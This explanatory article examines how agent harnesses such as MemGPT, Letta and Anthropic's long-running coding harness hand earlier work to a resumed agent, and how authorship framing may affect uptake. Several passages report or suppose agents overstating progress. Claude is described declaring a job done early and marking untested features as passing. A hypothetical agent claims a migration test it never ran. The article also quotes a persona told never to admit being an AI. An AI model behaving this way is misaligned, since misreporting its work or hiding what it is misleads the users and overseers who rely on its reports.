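# How agent harnesses present inherited memory: as the agent's own writing or as someone else's

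## How earlier work re-enters an agent's context

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, reading files, running commands and using the results to choose what to do next. The harness is the software around the model that assembles its input and runs its tools. On a long task, the record of the work becomes too long for the model to take in at once, so the harness has to continue from something shorter, such as a summary, a file of notes or a stored memory. Inherited memory is any text about earlier work that an agent receives in place of the full record. A resumed agent is a model call that continues the task from inherited memory.

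Some harnesses present inherited memory as the agent's own. Others present it as a summary from another model, and others don't state who wrote it. This presentation involves several choices that designers can make separately, and experiments are needed to find out whether they affect what the agent does next.

### Why the working record disappears

A language model keeps nothing between calls. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes it as a "stateless inference engine" that maps prompts to responses. He describes an agent as that engine inside a persistent loop, and the loop accumulates state.

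Commercial APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another) also work this way. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a developer who calls Claude models sends the full conversation with every request. After an agent has taken forty steps, its next request includes all forty.

Anthropic and OpenAI also offer to store the conversation on their own servers. The model still depends on having the relevant text in its input, though this storage can look like memory. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes a scheme in which a developer can pass the identifier of an earlier response instead of resending the text. OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens in the chain as input (a token is a word or a piece of one).

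The context window limits that input. OpenAI defines it as the maximum number of tokens in a single request, counting input, output and the model's reasoning. GPT-4o had a window of 128,000 tokens, and Anthropic lists several current models with a window of one million. A larger window only postpones the problem, since a coding agent can fill it with source files and its own responses. Anthropic's coding harness uses part of the window before the user types anything, loading instruction files, saved memory, tool names and descriptions of skills. Near the limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, a step known as compaction, which works the same way at the larger window size.

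Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, give a notation that makes it easier to see where authorship comes in, or fails to. Leaving out the index for which agent is acting, the action at step *t* is

$$a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, \mathcal{Q}), \qquad m_t = R(\mathcal{M}_t, o_t, \mathcal{Q}).$$

Here π is the agent's policy (in practice, the model responding to its input), *o* is what the agent currently observes, Q is the task, and *m* is the piece of memory that a retrieval step R pulls from the store M. The store itself changes in two stages:

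$$\mathcal{M}_{t+1} = E(F(\mathcal{M}_t, \phi_t)).$$

Formation (F) turns raw material (φ), such as tool outputs, reasoning and partial plans, into candidates for storage. Evolution (E) merges entries, resolves conflicts between them and discards some.

A plan can therefore be reworded at formation, lose its reasons at evolution and return at retrieval alongside material from elsewhere. The history visible to an agent may also include other agents' contributions. The equations have no term for who wrote *m*. A memory system can store that information, but the model can use it only if the harness includes it in the input, through the memory's wording, the text around it or the slot that holds it.

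### Message roles and their authority

A model tuned for conversation receives a list of messages, each with a role, and these roles are the slots. System messages contain standing instructions, user messages contain requests, assistant messages contain the model's earlier output, and tool results contain what a program returned, such as the contents of a file. OpenAI splits the system role in two, with system messages for itself and developer messages for the company that builds the application.

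Roles also determine which instruction takes priority in a conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition), the company's public account of how its models should behave, ranks system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages. Assistant messages, tool results, and quoted text within any message have no authority by default. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one prevails.

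OpenAI has revised this order since first publishing it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 edition lets models treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority in some cases, when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. A further edition followed on 29 October 2026. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with its predecessor and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The order describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully match the document, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reported. It therefore does not establish how much weight a given model will give to a given note.

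Under these rules, instructions in an assistant message do not bind the model, but the model can still rely on facts recorded there, such as a test failure.

Where a harness places inherited memory affects whether it counts as an instruction. Suppose a harness's summary contains the line "migrate the database first". In an assistant message, that line is a record of something the model produced earlier and has no authority. As plain text in a user message, it counts as a user's instruction. Later instructions override earlier ones at the same level, so a summary that garbles the user's original request could, on a literal reading, replace it. OpenAI's rules soften this by telling the model to set aside an instruction it suspects is mistaken and to consider intent as well as wording. If the harness puts the summary in quotation marks, the line has no authority unless a higher-level instruction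 grants it, such as a request to follow the plan in the quoted notes.

The role is also a weaker guide to where a message came from than its name suggests. OpenAI defines a role as the source of a message, but describes the user role as partly "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". The application, not the model, sets the role.

### Four features of framing

The contrast between "self-written" and "externally supplied" memory runs together four features of a text:

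- its producer, i.e. the model, person or program that in fact generated it;
- its message role, i.e. the slot in which it reaches the model;
- its authorship label, i.e. any words that attribute it to someone, such as "your previous answer" or "another language model";
- its grammatical voice, i.e. whether it refers to the agent as "I", "you" or "the assistant".

These vary independently. For example, the producer of text in the assistant role may be the developer rather than the model. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude, and that they can supply synthetic ones. A developer can also write the start of the model's next reply, a technique known as prefill. In Anthropic's demonstration, the user asks for the Latin for "ant" and offers three options, the developer writes "The answer is (" in the assistant's turn, and the model completes it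 with "C".

The mismatch can also arise without anyone composing a fake turn. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models, according to its announcement. In such a conversation, a GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4 model continues from replies that GPT-5.1 generated. Those replies are the newer model's own if authorship is defined by product or role, but not if it is defined by the network that generated them. The term "the same model" also needs defining when one copy of a model researches a question in a separate context window and returns only a summary to another copy.

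A summary's voice can also differ from the role of the message that carries it. A harness can ask the model that did the work to summarize it in the first person, then deliver the summary in a user message. The compaction prompt (the instruction that asks for the summary) can set the voice, while other code in the harness sets the role.

A harness can also mislabel who wrote a memory. Some agents have memory blocks, which are persistent, labelled sections of the prompt that the agent can edit. If a harness lets a second agent edit these blocks too, but the system message describes them as the main agent's own memory, the second agent's text is presented as the main agent's. A harness can also give a model a summary that the same model just wrote and attribute it to a different model.

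### One plan in four wordings

Suppose an agent is adding delivery addresses to an online shop. The shop's database has no column for them yet, and the API that the shop's app uses to fetch orders does not return them. In its first session, the agent plans to migrate the database (alter its structure and carry the existing records over) before changing the API, because otherwise the new API would query a column that does not exist and every request would fail. Then the context fills up, and the harness has to pass the plan on.

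| Form | Wording | Authorship label | Grammatical voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person note | "I will migrate the database before changing the API." | None | "I" |
| Second-person reminder | "You planned to migrate the database before changing the API." | The resumed agent, by implication | "you" |
| Third-person report | "The assistant planned to migrate the database before changing the API." | "The assistant", which may or may not mean the resumed agent | "the assistant" |
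| Handoff from another model | "Another language model worked on this task. It planned to migrate the database before changing the API." | Explicitly someone else | "it", for the earlier model |

The same model could have written all four sentences, and the harness could deliver any of them in any role. The order of work is the same in all four.

Who "I" and "you" refer to depends on the role of the message. In an assistant message, "I will migrate the database" is the model's own commitment. In a user message, it most naturally means that the user will do the migration, so the agent might reasonably wait. If the sentence arrives as a tool result because the agent has opened a file of notes, "I" is whoever wrote the file. In a second-person reminder placed in an assistant message, "you planned" appears to address the user. A harness can remove the ambiguity with a label such as "Notes from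 your earlier session", but then it has changed the label as well as the voice.

Tests of framing face the same difficulty. Replacing the first-person note with the handoff changes both the pronoun and the attribution, so a difference in the agent's behaviour would not show which change mattered. A cleaner comparison keeps the plan, its position and its role fixed and changes one feature. Even then, a small change of wording can alter more than intended. Shortening the reminder to "Migrate the database before changing the API" turns it into a command, whereas "you planned to" reports an intention that the agent might since have had reason to drop.

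### Uptake and its costs

Uptake is the degree to which a resumed agent acts on the plans and claims in its inherited memory. For the plan above, uptake is judged by whether the agent changes the database or the API first. For a claim such as "the backup is complete", it is judged by whether the agent relies on the claim and goes ahead or looks for the backup. An agent that endorses a plan in its reply but then does something else shows low uptake.

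Doing what the plan recommends doesn't fully establish uptake either, because a competent agent might have chosen the same order without the note. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents migrate the database first in 70 of 100 runs without the note and in 90 of 100 runs with it. The note has then raised the rate by 20 percentage points. Measuring the effect of an authorship label would require comparing two groups that both receive the note, but under different labels.

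High uptake of inherited memory is good only when the memory is accurate. If a colleague migrated the database between the two sessions, the note is out of date, and an agent that follows it without checking may run the migration again and damage customer records. The earlier session may also have been wrong from the start, in which case the agent repeats its mistake in work that looks fresh. OpenAI asks for extra care with tool calls whose effects are difficult or impossible to reverse, and a migration can easily be one.

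Rejecting the plan needlessly also does harm. The resumed agent has to repeat the investigation that produced the plan, which uses up context it needs for the rest of the task. If the migration is half finished, switching to the API leaves the shop's code running against a partly migrated database. The user may also have approved the order of work in a conversation that the harness has since removed. The resumed agent now sees that approval as just another line in a note, and if it dismisses the line as some other model's opinion, it overrides the user's decision without any sign that it has done so.

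A quick check often avoids both problems. One query shows whether the address column already exists, no matter who wrote the note. But if the summary left out why the first session chose this order, or whether the user agreed to it, a query cannot recover that.

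## MemGPT and Letta: memory that the agent edits

MemGPT is a harness in which the model decides, while it works, what to write down for later. Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023), in *MemGPT*, modelled it on virtual memory, in which an operating system moves data between fast main memory and a slower disk so that programs seem to have more memory than the machine has. In MemGPT, the context window serves as main memory, external databases serve as the disk, and the model moves text between them by calling functions. The project continues as Letta, a company and an open-source platform for agents that keep their memory between conversations.

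Such an agent chose and worded part of the text it inherits. The developer, a summarizer or a second agent wrote the rest, and some of that text appears in the same place and under the same headings as the agent's own.

### What the model receives

Every MemGPT prompt has three parts. The first is the system instructions, which describe the kinds of memory available and the functions for using them. The agent cannot change these instructions. The second is the working context, a block of text with a fixed maximum size. The agent can change this text only by calling a function. In a chat application, it holds facts about the user and about the persona the agent is playing. The third is the message queue, which contains the recent conversation, including the agent's function calls, their results and any warnings from the harness.

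Two stores lie outside the prompt. Recall storage keeps every message, and archival storage keeps documents and any notes the agent saves there. The model sees their contents only after it searches for them. When a search finds an old message, the harness adds it to the back of the queue.

Letta divides the working context into memory blocks. According to Letta, each block has a label, text, a size limit and sometimes a description of its purpose. MemGPT's original chat agents had two blocks, "human" for facts about the user and "persona" for the agent's picture of itself. A developer can mark a block as read-only or change its text directly. Several agents can share one block.

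Memory blocks attached to an agent sit inside its system prompt, according to Letta's *Introduction to Stateful Agents*. An agent that copies a conclusion from its own reply into a block therefore moves it from the bottom of OpenAI's ranking of message roles to the top. If the online shop's agent saves "migrate the database first" in a block and the user later asks it to start with the API, a model that applied the ranking very literally would follow the block. A sensible model would treat the block as a record of an earlier plan and do what the user asked, but it couldn't infer this from the block's position in the prompt alone.

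### One edit, from tool call to next prompt

Suppose that the shop's agent keeps a block labelled "project", which contains the sentence "I will migrate the database before changing the API." The user then mentions that a colleague migrated the database last night. *Letta*, an independent review of the platform's source code last updated in May 2026, describes how the harness carries out an edit. Together with the account of Packer and colleagues, it gives this sequence:

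1. The harness adds the user's message to the queue and sends the whole prompt to the model.
2. The model responds with a call to the function `core_memory_replace`. The call names the "project" block, the old sentence and a new one: "A colleague has migrated the database. I will change the API next."
3. The harness parses the call and checks its arguments. If the developer has made the block read-only, the edit fails.
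4. The harness replaces the sentence and saves the new version of the block in its database.
5. It rebuilds the system prompt from the saved blocks and adds the function's result to the queue. An error message would reach the model in the same way, so that it could try again.
6. At the next call, the model finds the new sentence in its system prompt. The old one has gone from the block.

In the original MemGPT, step 6 followed immediately only if the model's function call included a request for another turn. Otherwise the harness waited for the next event, such as a message from the user or a timer. Letta has since added functions that insert text at a given line, apply a patch to several blocks or rewrite a whole block.

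For some time after the edit, the prompt contains both the new sentence and the function call that produced it, because the call is still in the queue. The call is good evidence that the model wrote the sentence. When the harness later removes old messages to make room, it removes the call too, and the sentence stays in the prompt without that evidence.

The sentence also loses its source. The agent learned about the migration from the user and didn't check it, but the block states it as fact. According to the code review, this is the weakest part of Letta's record-keeping. The database stores message identifiers and past versions of blocks, but a statement in a block may have no link to the conversation it was based on unless the agent writes that down too.

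### Whose "I" the persona block contains

Letta's system prompt presents the memory blocks as the agent's to manage. According to the code review, the prompt makes memory editing part of the agent's identity, and the older MemGPT version also names the functions for each store. The harness adds the number of earlier messages in recall storage and the number of archival entries, so the agent knows there is more to find.

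The persona block is often written in the agent's own voice. In the chat experiments of Packer and colleagues, the persona instructions began "The following is information about myself." The rest, including the order never to admit to being an AI, was in the same voice. An older page of Letta's documentation gives "I am docbot and must answer user questions" as a sample persona.

Personas are sometimes written in the second person instead of the first. Packer and colleagues did this for their document and lookup tasks ("You are MemGPT DOC-QA bot"). A sample persona block in *Sleep-time agents*, a later page of Letta's documentation, reads "You are a helpful assistant." The two voices appear in different tasks and examples, so we can't tell from them whether voice makes a difference.

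In all these examples, a developer wrote the persona before the agent had done anything. "I am docbot" is therefore written in the first person by someone other than the agent, and it appears in the system role under a label that encourages the model to treat it as a description of itself. The agent may add to the block later. In Letta's example, an agent says it prefers vanilla ice cream and saves the preference in its persona block so that it gives the same answer next time. Here the model is meant to adopt what the block says, because it has no separate tastes to check the note against and the preference lasts through the note.

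A plan in a "project" block is different because the agent can check it against the database, which either has the new column or doesn't. But both kinds of statement can begin with "I" and appear a few lines apart in the same system prompt, and the format doesn't show which ones the agent should simply adopt and which it should verify.

### The summary that the agent does not write

The agent doesn't have to edit its blocks. The queue still fills up, and the harness has to remove messages even if the agent has saved nothing from them.

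MemGPT handles a filling context window in two stages. When the prompt reaches a warning level, for example 70 per cent of the window, the harness inserts a system message warning the agent about memory pressure. The agent can then copy what it wants to keep into its working context or archival storage. When the prompt reaches a second level, for example the full window, the harness replaces a batch of messages with a summary. GPT-4 had a window of 8,192 tokens in the MemGPT experiments, so the example settings would trigger the warning at about 5,700 tokens. If the batch took up half the window, the harness would remove about 4,100 tokens at once.

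The summary is recursive, which means that each new one absorbs the one before:

$$s_{k+1} = \mathrm{summarize}(s_k, E_k).$$

Here $s_k$ is the current summary and $E_k$ is the batch of messages that the harness is removing. The first summary, $s_1$, covers only the first batch. By the fifth summary, a decision from that batch has been summarized five times, and each round can drop the reason for the decision or the name of the person who made it. The original messages remain in recall storage, but the agent will search for them only if it suspects that something is missing.

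The agent doesn't choose the wording of this text, and a different model may have written it. In *Recursive Summary Info*, raunakdoesdev (2023) asked how the summaries in the MemGPT paper were made, and Packer replied that he believed the team had used GPT-4 throughout, including for the summarizer. If so, when the agent ran on GPT-4, the same model wrote its summaries in a separate call. Packer replied in November 2023, before the team finished the version of the paper whose results are discussed below, so his answer may not cover every run in that version.

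Letta now usually has a different model from the agent's own write the summary. By default, according to Letta's *Compaction (summarization)*, Claude Haiku 4.5 writes it for agents on Anthropic's models, GPT-5 mini for agents on OpenAI's, and Gemini 2.5 Flash for agents on Google's. The agent's own model is the default only if Letta doesn't recognize the provider. So an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 will normally resume from a smaller model's summary of its work, unless the developer has picked another summarizer.

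By default, Letta summarizes about the oldest 30 per cent of the messages and keeps the rest word for word. If the result is still too long, Letta enlarges the summarized part in steps of about 10 percentage points. Developers can instead have the whole conversation summarized. Both methods have a "self-compaction" version, in which the summarizer also receives the agent's system prompt and tool definitions. The request for a summary is then added as a user message inside the agent's existing context. This version is mainly meant to save money, because a provider can reuse its stored processing of a prompt whose beginning hasn't changed.

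The "self" in "self-compaction" is misleading because these modes use the same default summarizers as the others. A smaller model can therefore receive the agent's persona and memory blocks and write the summary in the agent's role. Whether the agent wrote that summary depends, again, on whether we attribute authorship to the role or to the network that generated the text.

Whether the summary is in the first or third person depends on the prompt that the summarizer receives. Letta's instructions for configuring this step, *Compaction prompts*, include a sample prompt for the self-compaction mode. The sample describes the messages as "being evicted from the BEGINNING of your context window", which treats the conversation as the summarizer's own. It then asks for a detailed summary of "what happened in these messages" and forbids the summarizer to continue the conversation or call tools. It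 doesn't specify whether to write "I", "you" or "the agent". Letta's list of requirements for a custom prompt also omits grammatical person, although it covers active goals, exact user requests, errors and corrections. With a prompt like this, the summarizer could write "I decided to migrate first" in one summary and "the assistant decided to migrate first" in the next.

In the original design, Packer and colleagues put the summary in a system message at the front of the queue. Letta now sends it as a user message. A December 2025 bug report by tylerstraub, *Unicode characters appear double-escaped in system_alert.message from summarization*, reproduces a response from a self-hosted Letta server in which the summary has the message type "user_message". The message contains a structured record of type "system_alert", whose text opens "Note: prior messages". The code review also describes Letta's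 summaries as user-style messages.

The outer slot therefore attributes the summary to the user, while the inner label attributes it to the system, and in most cases neither produced it. This could matter for the shop's agent if the summary garbles an instruction. In MemGPT's system message, the garbled version would outrank the user's real one. In Letta's user message, it has the same rank as the user's real messages, and later ones override it because Letta places the summary before the messages it keeps. But if the instruction survives only in the summary, the kept messages contain no correct version to override the garbled one.

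### Sleep-time agents

In April 2025, Letta's *Sleep-time Compute* introduced a design with two agents. The primary agent talks to the user, calls tools and can search its old messages and archival storage, but it has no functions for editing its memory blocks. The sleep-time agent has those functions and rewrites the primary agent's blocks in the background.

Letta gave practical reasons for the split. An agent that has to manage its memory during a conversation responds more slowly, and handling two sets of tools may make it less reliable. Memories that build up one small edit at a time also become disorganized, and a background agent can take more time to reorganize them.

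By default, the sleep-time agent runs after every five steps of the primary agent. It receives the new messages, decides what to keep, and writes the result, which Letta calls "learned context", into blocks that the two agents share. The agents can run on different models. Letta advised using the stronger model for the sleep-time agent, since nobody is waiting for its answer. It suggested GPT-4o mini for the primary agent and GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the sleep-time agent.

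The primary agent then sees the changed text in its system prompt at its next call. According to the code review, the prompt shows each block's description, current size, size limit, text and any read-only marker. None of this shows who last edited the block. A sentence from the background agent looks the same as one from the developer, or one that the primary agent wrote before someone switched the feature on.

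The primary agent would naturally assume that the memory is its own writing, since the block may still be called "persona" and may still use "I". But the agent has no function that could have made the edit, which suggests that something else made it. It isn't clear that a model would infer this unprompted, and no experiment on these systems has tested it.

The assumption matters more because the background agent makes inferences as well as copying. *Optimizing `memory_persona` block*, a thread on Letta's forum, reproduces the default persona of a sleep-time agent, which is also written in the first person and includes the line, "I am an expert conversation memory agent". Its listed abilities include finding patterns in the user's behaviour and making inferences from memory. The shop's sleep-time agent might notice that the primary agent tested two database changes on a copy, and write "I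 always test migrations on a copy first" in the shared block. The primary agent would inherit a claim about its own habits that it never made. If it relied on that claim, it could tell the user that it had tested a migration when it had not.

Sharing can also help. A stronger model reading the same messages may notice that the order of work depends on a missing column and add this reason, which the primary agent had left out of the plan. The other agent's rewrite makes the plan more useful, but labelling it as outside advice could lead the primary agent to give it too little weight. An accurate label might say that a background agent maintains these notes from the primary agent's own conversations, so that they don't seem to come from a stranger.

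### Memory as files

By 2026 Letta had moved most of this into files. Letta's *MemFS* describes a memory filesystem that belongs to the agent, which edits it with ordinary file tools. Git, the version-control system programmers use for code, records each saved change. An edit stays on the local machine until the agent commits it (saves it as a recorded version) and pushes it to the shared copy, which makes it part of the agent's memory everywhere. Letta now says all its agents use this memory system, though its documentation has also listed self-hosted Docker servers as an exception that keeps the older blocks.

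The new format keeps much of the old framing. The block labelled "persona" becomes a file, `persona.md`. The harness loads every file in a folder named "system" into the system prompt on each turn, and the agent has to open other files when it needs them. Letta's sample file begins "I am a Letta agent", under a description that starts "Who I am, what I value". In the code the independent review examined, agents with this kind of memory receive part of it in a prompt section tagged "self".

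Background agents also write to this memory, in a process Letta calls "dreaming" or reflection. The harness launches a subagent, a separate model call with its own context and a limited job, which reviews recent conversations and updates the files. According to Letta's *Memory & dreaming*, the user can choose to run this after a set number of steps or when compaction takes place. With the second setting, a summarizer condenses the old messages for the current conversation while a reflection agent draws lessons from recent conversations for all future ones. This system is separate from the server's older sleep-time feature, and Letta warns users not to mix the two.

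A reflection agent that edits `persona.md` has to either write "I" to mean the main agent or break the file's first-person voice. The main agent later reads the result as part of its own description.

When Letta's "Agent reviews before applying" setting is on, the main agent helps decide what goes into the memory it will later read. It reviews the proposed changes in a second background conversation and can revise them before they take effect. This review happens outside the conversation that the user sees, and the user isn't asked for permission. A later conversation inherits only the approved file, so the model there has to rely on the approval without seeing the review. Because all of an agent's conversations share one memory, even a note that the main agent wrote unaided may come from a conversation that the current one has no record of.

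Git makes authorship easier to recover than it was with blocks. Letta says the reflection process saves its changes with explanatory messages, so an agent that doubts a line can look up when it changed and the reason given. The harness puts the current files in the prompt but not their history, so the agent has to check the repository for it.

### Whether self-editing improves results

The best-known measurement comes from the MemGPT paper. Packer and colleagues used chats in which pairs of people kept the same personas over five sessions of roughly a dozen messages each. They added a sixth session with one question about an earlier session, such as the name of the place where they had gone for lunch. A language model judged the answers against a reference answer.

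| Model | Accuracy with a summary only | Accuracy with MemGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.7% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4 | 32.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.3% | 93.4% |

These gains are large, but MemGPT could search the complete messages, while the baseline received a lossy summary of the five sessions. A summary will often omit details such as where two people had lunch, and rewording it can't restore them. Another language model wrote the questions, with instructions to avoid any that the persona descriptions could answer. The test therefore mainly measures how well an agent searches old messages, and much less whether it keeps good notes about itself and its user.

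Packer and colleagues could have compared MemGPT with a stronger baseline, a model that had read the full conversation. At the rough figure of 50 tokens per message used elsewhere in the paper, all five sessions come to about 3,000 tokens, which would have fit in GPT-4's context window. This comparison would have shown what search and self-editing add when both systems have the same information.

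The instructions also differed. The baseline was told to reply "NO ANSWER" if it lacked the information, MemGPT was told to give its best guess, and the judge was told to be generous. Guessing could have helped MemGPT a little, but it can hardly explain a gap of 60 percentage points on questions this specific. The framing differed too, since the baseline's prompt referred to "your prior conversations" and MemGPT's persona used "myself". These scores can't separate any effect of that framing from the effects of search and guessing.

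A second experiment comes closer to testing self-edited memory. Packer and colleagues had MemGPT write an opening message for a new session and measured how closely it matched facts about the user's persona. The best of the three models scored 0.868 on the main measure, compared with 0.800 for openers written by people. The team observed that storing information in the working context was key to this result. But the published comparison doesn't include MemGPT without a working context, or with one written by someone else, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the agent doing the writing.

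The remaining tests concern lookup. In one, the model had to follow a chain of keys, each leading to the next, through a list of 140 key-value pairs. GPT-4 alone fell to zero accuracy by the third link, while GPT-4 with MemGPT was unaffected up to the fourth, the longest tested. Its prompt included an instruction, in capitals, not to stop searching until it had verified that the result was not another key. This is evidence that repeated search and firm instructions help, but the test did not involve the agent's memory of itself.

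Letta's results for sleep-time agents have a similar limit. Letta reported that thinking about the material in advance improved the trade-off between accuracy and computation at answer time on mathematics benchmarks. The benefit could come entirely from the extra thinking, regardless of whose notes the answering model is told it is reading. To test whether the framing matters, an experimenter could give every primary agent the same notes from a background agent and tell only half the primary agents that the notes were their own. That label would not be plainly false if the background agent ran on the same model.

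## Progress files that one session leaves for the next

Letta loads an agent's main memory files into its system prompt. A progress file instead stays in the project folder beside the code, and the agent has to open it in each new session. A session is one run of an agent that starts with an empty context window. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a harness that uses a progress file while Claude builds a web application over many sessions. The test project was a copy of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site.

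Anthropic built the harness on its Claude Agent SDK, a general toolkit for agents that already included compaction. Even with compaction, Claude Opus 4.5 failed to build a production-quality application when it ran in a loop with only a short request such as "build a clone of claude.ai". The summaries from compaction did not always give the next agent clear instructions.

### The initializer and the coding sessions

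The first session in Anthropic's harness is the initializer agent. It writes no features. It creates four things for later sessions:

- `feature_list.json`, which expands the user's request into separate features, each with steps for testing it and a field called `passes` that starts as false;
- `init.sh`, a script that starts the application on a development server;
- `claude-progress.txt`, a log of what the agents have done;
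- a first commit in Git, so that later sessions can see and undo changes.

For the claude.ai copy, the list ran to more than 200 features. Every later session is a coding agent. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two members of Anthropic's Applied AI team, set out its procedure:

1. Find the working directory and read the progress record.
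2. Run `init.sh` and check that the basic functions still work.
3. Choose one feature whose tests do not yet pass.
4. Build it and try it out in a real browser, using an automation tool called Puppeteer.
5. If it works, commit the code and mark the feature as passing.
6. If features remain, start another session with fresh context.

Before it ends, the session also writes a summary of its progress in `claude-progress.txt`.

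A session has much more freedom in some of these records than in others. In the feature list, a coding agent may change only the `passes` field, and strongly worded instructions tell it not to remove or edit tests. Anthropic stored the list as JSON because Claude was less likely to overwrite a JSON file than a Markdown one. The progress file is free prose, so a session can describe its work there in any voice and with any degree of confidence, but it can't redefine what counts as finished without breaking an explicit rule.

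### Same agent or successor

Anthropic compares an agent's work across sessions to a software project staffed by engineers in shifts, where each new engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift. In this comparison, a colleague wrote the progress file. But Anthropic says in a footnote that the initializer and the coding agent are separate "agents" only because their first user prompts differ. They have the same system prompt, tools and harness. Unless a developer switches models between sessions, the same model writes and reads the notes.

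The blog flyingpenguin also objected to the comparison. Its post *Solving Anthropic Memory Gaps in Long-Running Agents* argues that engineers who hand over a shift have the same role and standing, whereas the initializer shapes the whole project for every later session. The objection is right about the first handoff. Prabaker and Wilson later acknowledged that an initializer that listed hundreds of features could force later sessions to carry out its mistaken design decisions. The comparison fits handoffs between coding sessions better, since those sessions have the same role.

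Anthropic published example code with its post, including the prompts. Two templates in AZ Computer Guru's (2026) code repository appear to adapt those prompts. The templates credit no source, but they use the same file names and much the same procedure. They replace the JSON feature list with tools that fetch one feature at a time. Some of their wording may therefore be the adapter's and not Anthropic's.

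The two templates address the model differently. The initializer template from AZ Computer Guru describes the model as "the FIRST agent" and its job as laying the foundation for "all future coding agents", which presents later sessions as its successors. The coding template opens with the statement that the model is continuing a long task in a fresh context window and has "no memory of previous sessions". That suggests one agent that has forgotten its earlier work, although nearly the same wording would suit a newcomer taking over someone else's task.

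The coding template then attributes the earlier work to another session rather than to "you". It includes the warning that "the previous session may have introduced bugs", and it calls the contents of the progress file notes from previous sessions. But when the session updates the file at the end, the instruction is to describe "what you accomplished this session". A paragraph in the file is therefore presented as the agent's own account when it is written, and as an earlier session's account when a model next reads it.

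The template lists five things to record: what the session accomplished, which tests it completed, any issues it found or fixed, what to work on next and how many tests pass overall. It doesn't include the reasons for a decision or whether the decision came from the user. It also doesn't specify whether the notes should use "I", "you" or "the agent".

### What changes when the agent opens a file

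Anthropic's sample session begins with the model saying that it will get its bearings. The model then calls a tool to read `claude-progress.txt`, and the notes come back as a tool result, in a different part of the context from Letta's memory blocks. The model receives the notes because it asked for the file, and if it skipped that step, it would inherit the code without the notes that explain it.

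Under OpenAI's published ranking of message roles, a tool result has no authority by default. That ranking governs OpenAI's models, and Claude may weigh a file differently. In this harness, though, the user prompt gives authority to some parts of the inherited material and not to others. In the version from AZ Computer Guru, the agent has to take its next feature from a tool and trust the tool's choice. If the progress file recommended a different feature, the agent would have to follow the tool and treat the file's plan as background information, whoever wrote it.

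The agent can also compare the notes with the project. Suppose the online shop's progress file reads, "Database migrated. Change the API next." The new session can look up the commit that altered the database and run the shop's tests. If the change was faulty, it can use Git to return to a working version. An agent that inherits only a summary could do this too if it has the tools, but the template requires the session to test one or two features already marked as passing before it builds anything new. If one fails, the session must set `passes` back to false and repair the feature first.

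Checking notes against the code makes authorship matter less for claims about the software. It doesn't help with a claim such as "the user approved this design", because the approval leaves no trace in the code. The session that wrote the note may also have credited the approval to the wrong person.

Checks are also limited by the tools a session uses. Claude could not see the browser's built-in alert boxes through Puppeteer, and Anthropic found more bugs in features that relied on those boxes. A later session that rechecks such a feature with the same tool will probably miss the same bugs, and its agreement with the earlier session's note would then look like independent confirmation.

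A plain text file has no field for its author. A user or a colleague can edit `claude-progress.txt` between sessions, and the next model will see one continuous document. Git records an author for each commit, but the template uses the short form of the history, which lists the last 20 commits by identifier and first line of the message, without the author. Even the full record can leave authorship unclear. The commit that added AZ Computer Guru's templates appears under Mike Swanson's name, and its last line credits Claude Sonnet 4.5 as co-author, without indicating which of them wrote which lines.

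### Progress mistaken for completion

Anthropic described two main failures that led to this design. In the first, Claude tried to build the whole application at once and ran out of context partway through a feature. Claude then began the next session with half-written, undocumented code, had to guess what had happened, and spent much of the session getting the application to work again. The second failure tended to occur later in a project, when Claude began a new session, saw that earlier sessions had made progress, and declared the job done.

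In the second failure, the agent had a working application and no list of what was missing. It didn't need to believe a false note or place too much trust in its own past work to make this mistake, and an engineer new to the project might have made it too. Anthropic's remedy was the list of features that all start as failing, which the agent can check the application against. This would work equally well if a different model had written the earlier code.

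Claude often marked a feature as complete after testing parts of the code, without noticing that it didn't work for someone using the site. Anthropic gave Claude browser tools and told it to test as a human user would, and reported that this dramatically improved performance. Claude also wasted time during sessions working out how to run the application, so the initializer now writes `init.sh`.

Anthropic gave no success rates for the harness with and without the progress file. Its account is good evidence that these failures happen and that its engineers found the combined remedies useful. It can't show how much of the improvement came from the notes, because the harness also changed the size of each task, the tests and the startup routine.

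### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic revised the design in a follow-up post, which InfoQ (2026) covered in April. The post describes two ways to continue after the context fills up. In a context reset, the harness clears the window and starts what Anthropic calls a fresh agent, which receives a structured handoff with the previous agent's state and next steps. In compaction, "the same agent" continues from a summary.

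Compaction and context resets both send text to a model that has no other memory of the work. The difference between the same agent and a fresh one lies in how the harness arranges that text. This difference still had practical consequences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work too early as it approached what it believed was its context limit, a behavior Anthropic calls context anxiety. Resets solved this problem well enough, but compaction did not.

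Anthropic did not compare the same handoff labeled as the model's own writing and as someone else's, so we can't tell whether Sonnet 4.5 worked better after a reset because it was treated as a successor rather than a continuing agent. A reset also removes the old conversation completely and replaces it with files in a set format. Anthropic's own explanation is that the model needed a clean slate, which doesn't depend on whom it regards as the author of the handoff.

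The reset then became unnecessary. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 largely no longer stopped early, so the revised harness runs each agent in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Prabaker and Wilson date the change one model later, to Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* also attributes early stopping to Sonnet 4.5 and cites the resets as an example of how harness assumptions can become outdated as models improve.

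The revised harness replaced the initializer and coding agent with three roles:

- a planner, which expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification;
- a generator, which builds the application;
- an evaluator, which uses the running application in a browser and reports faults.

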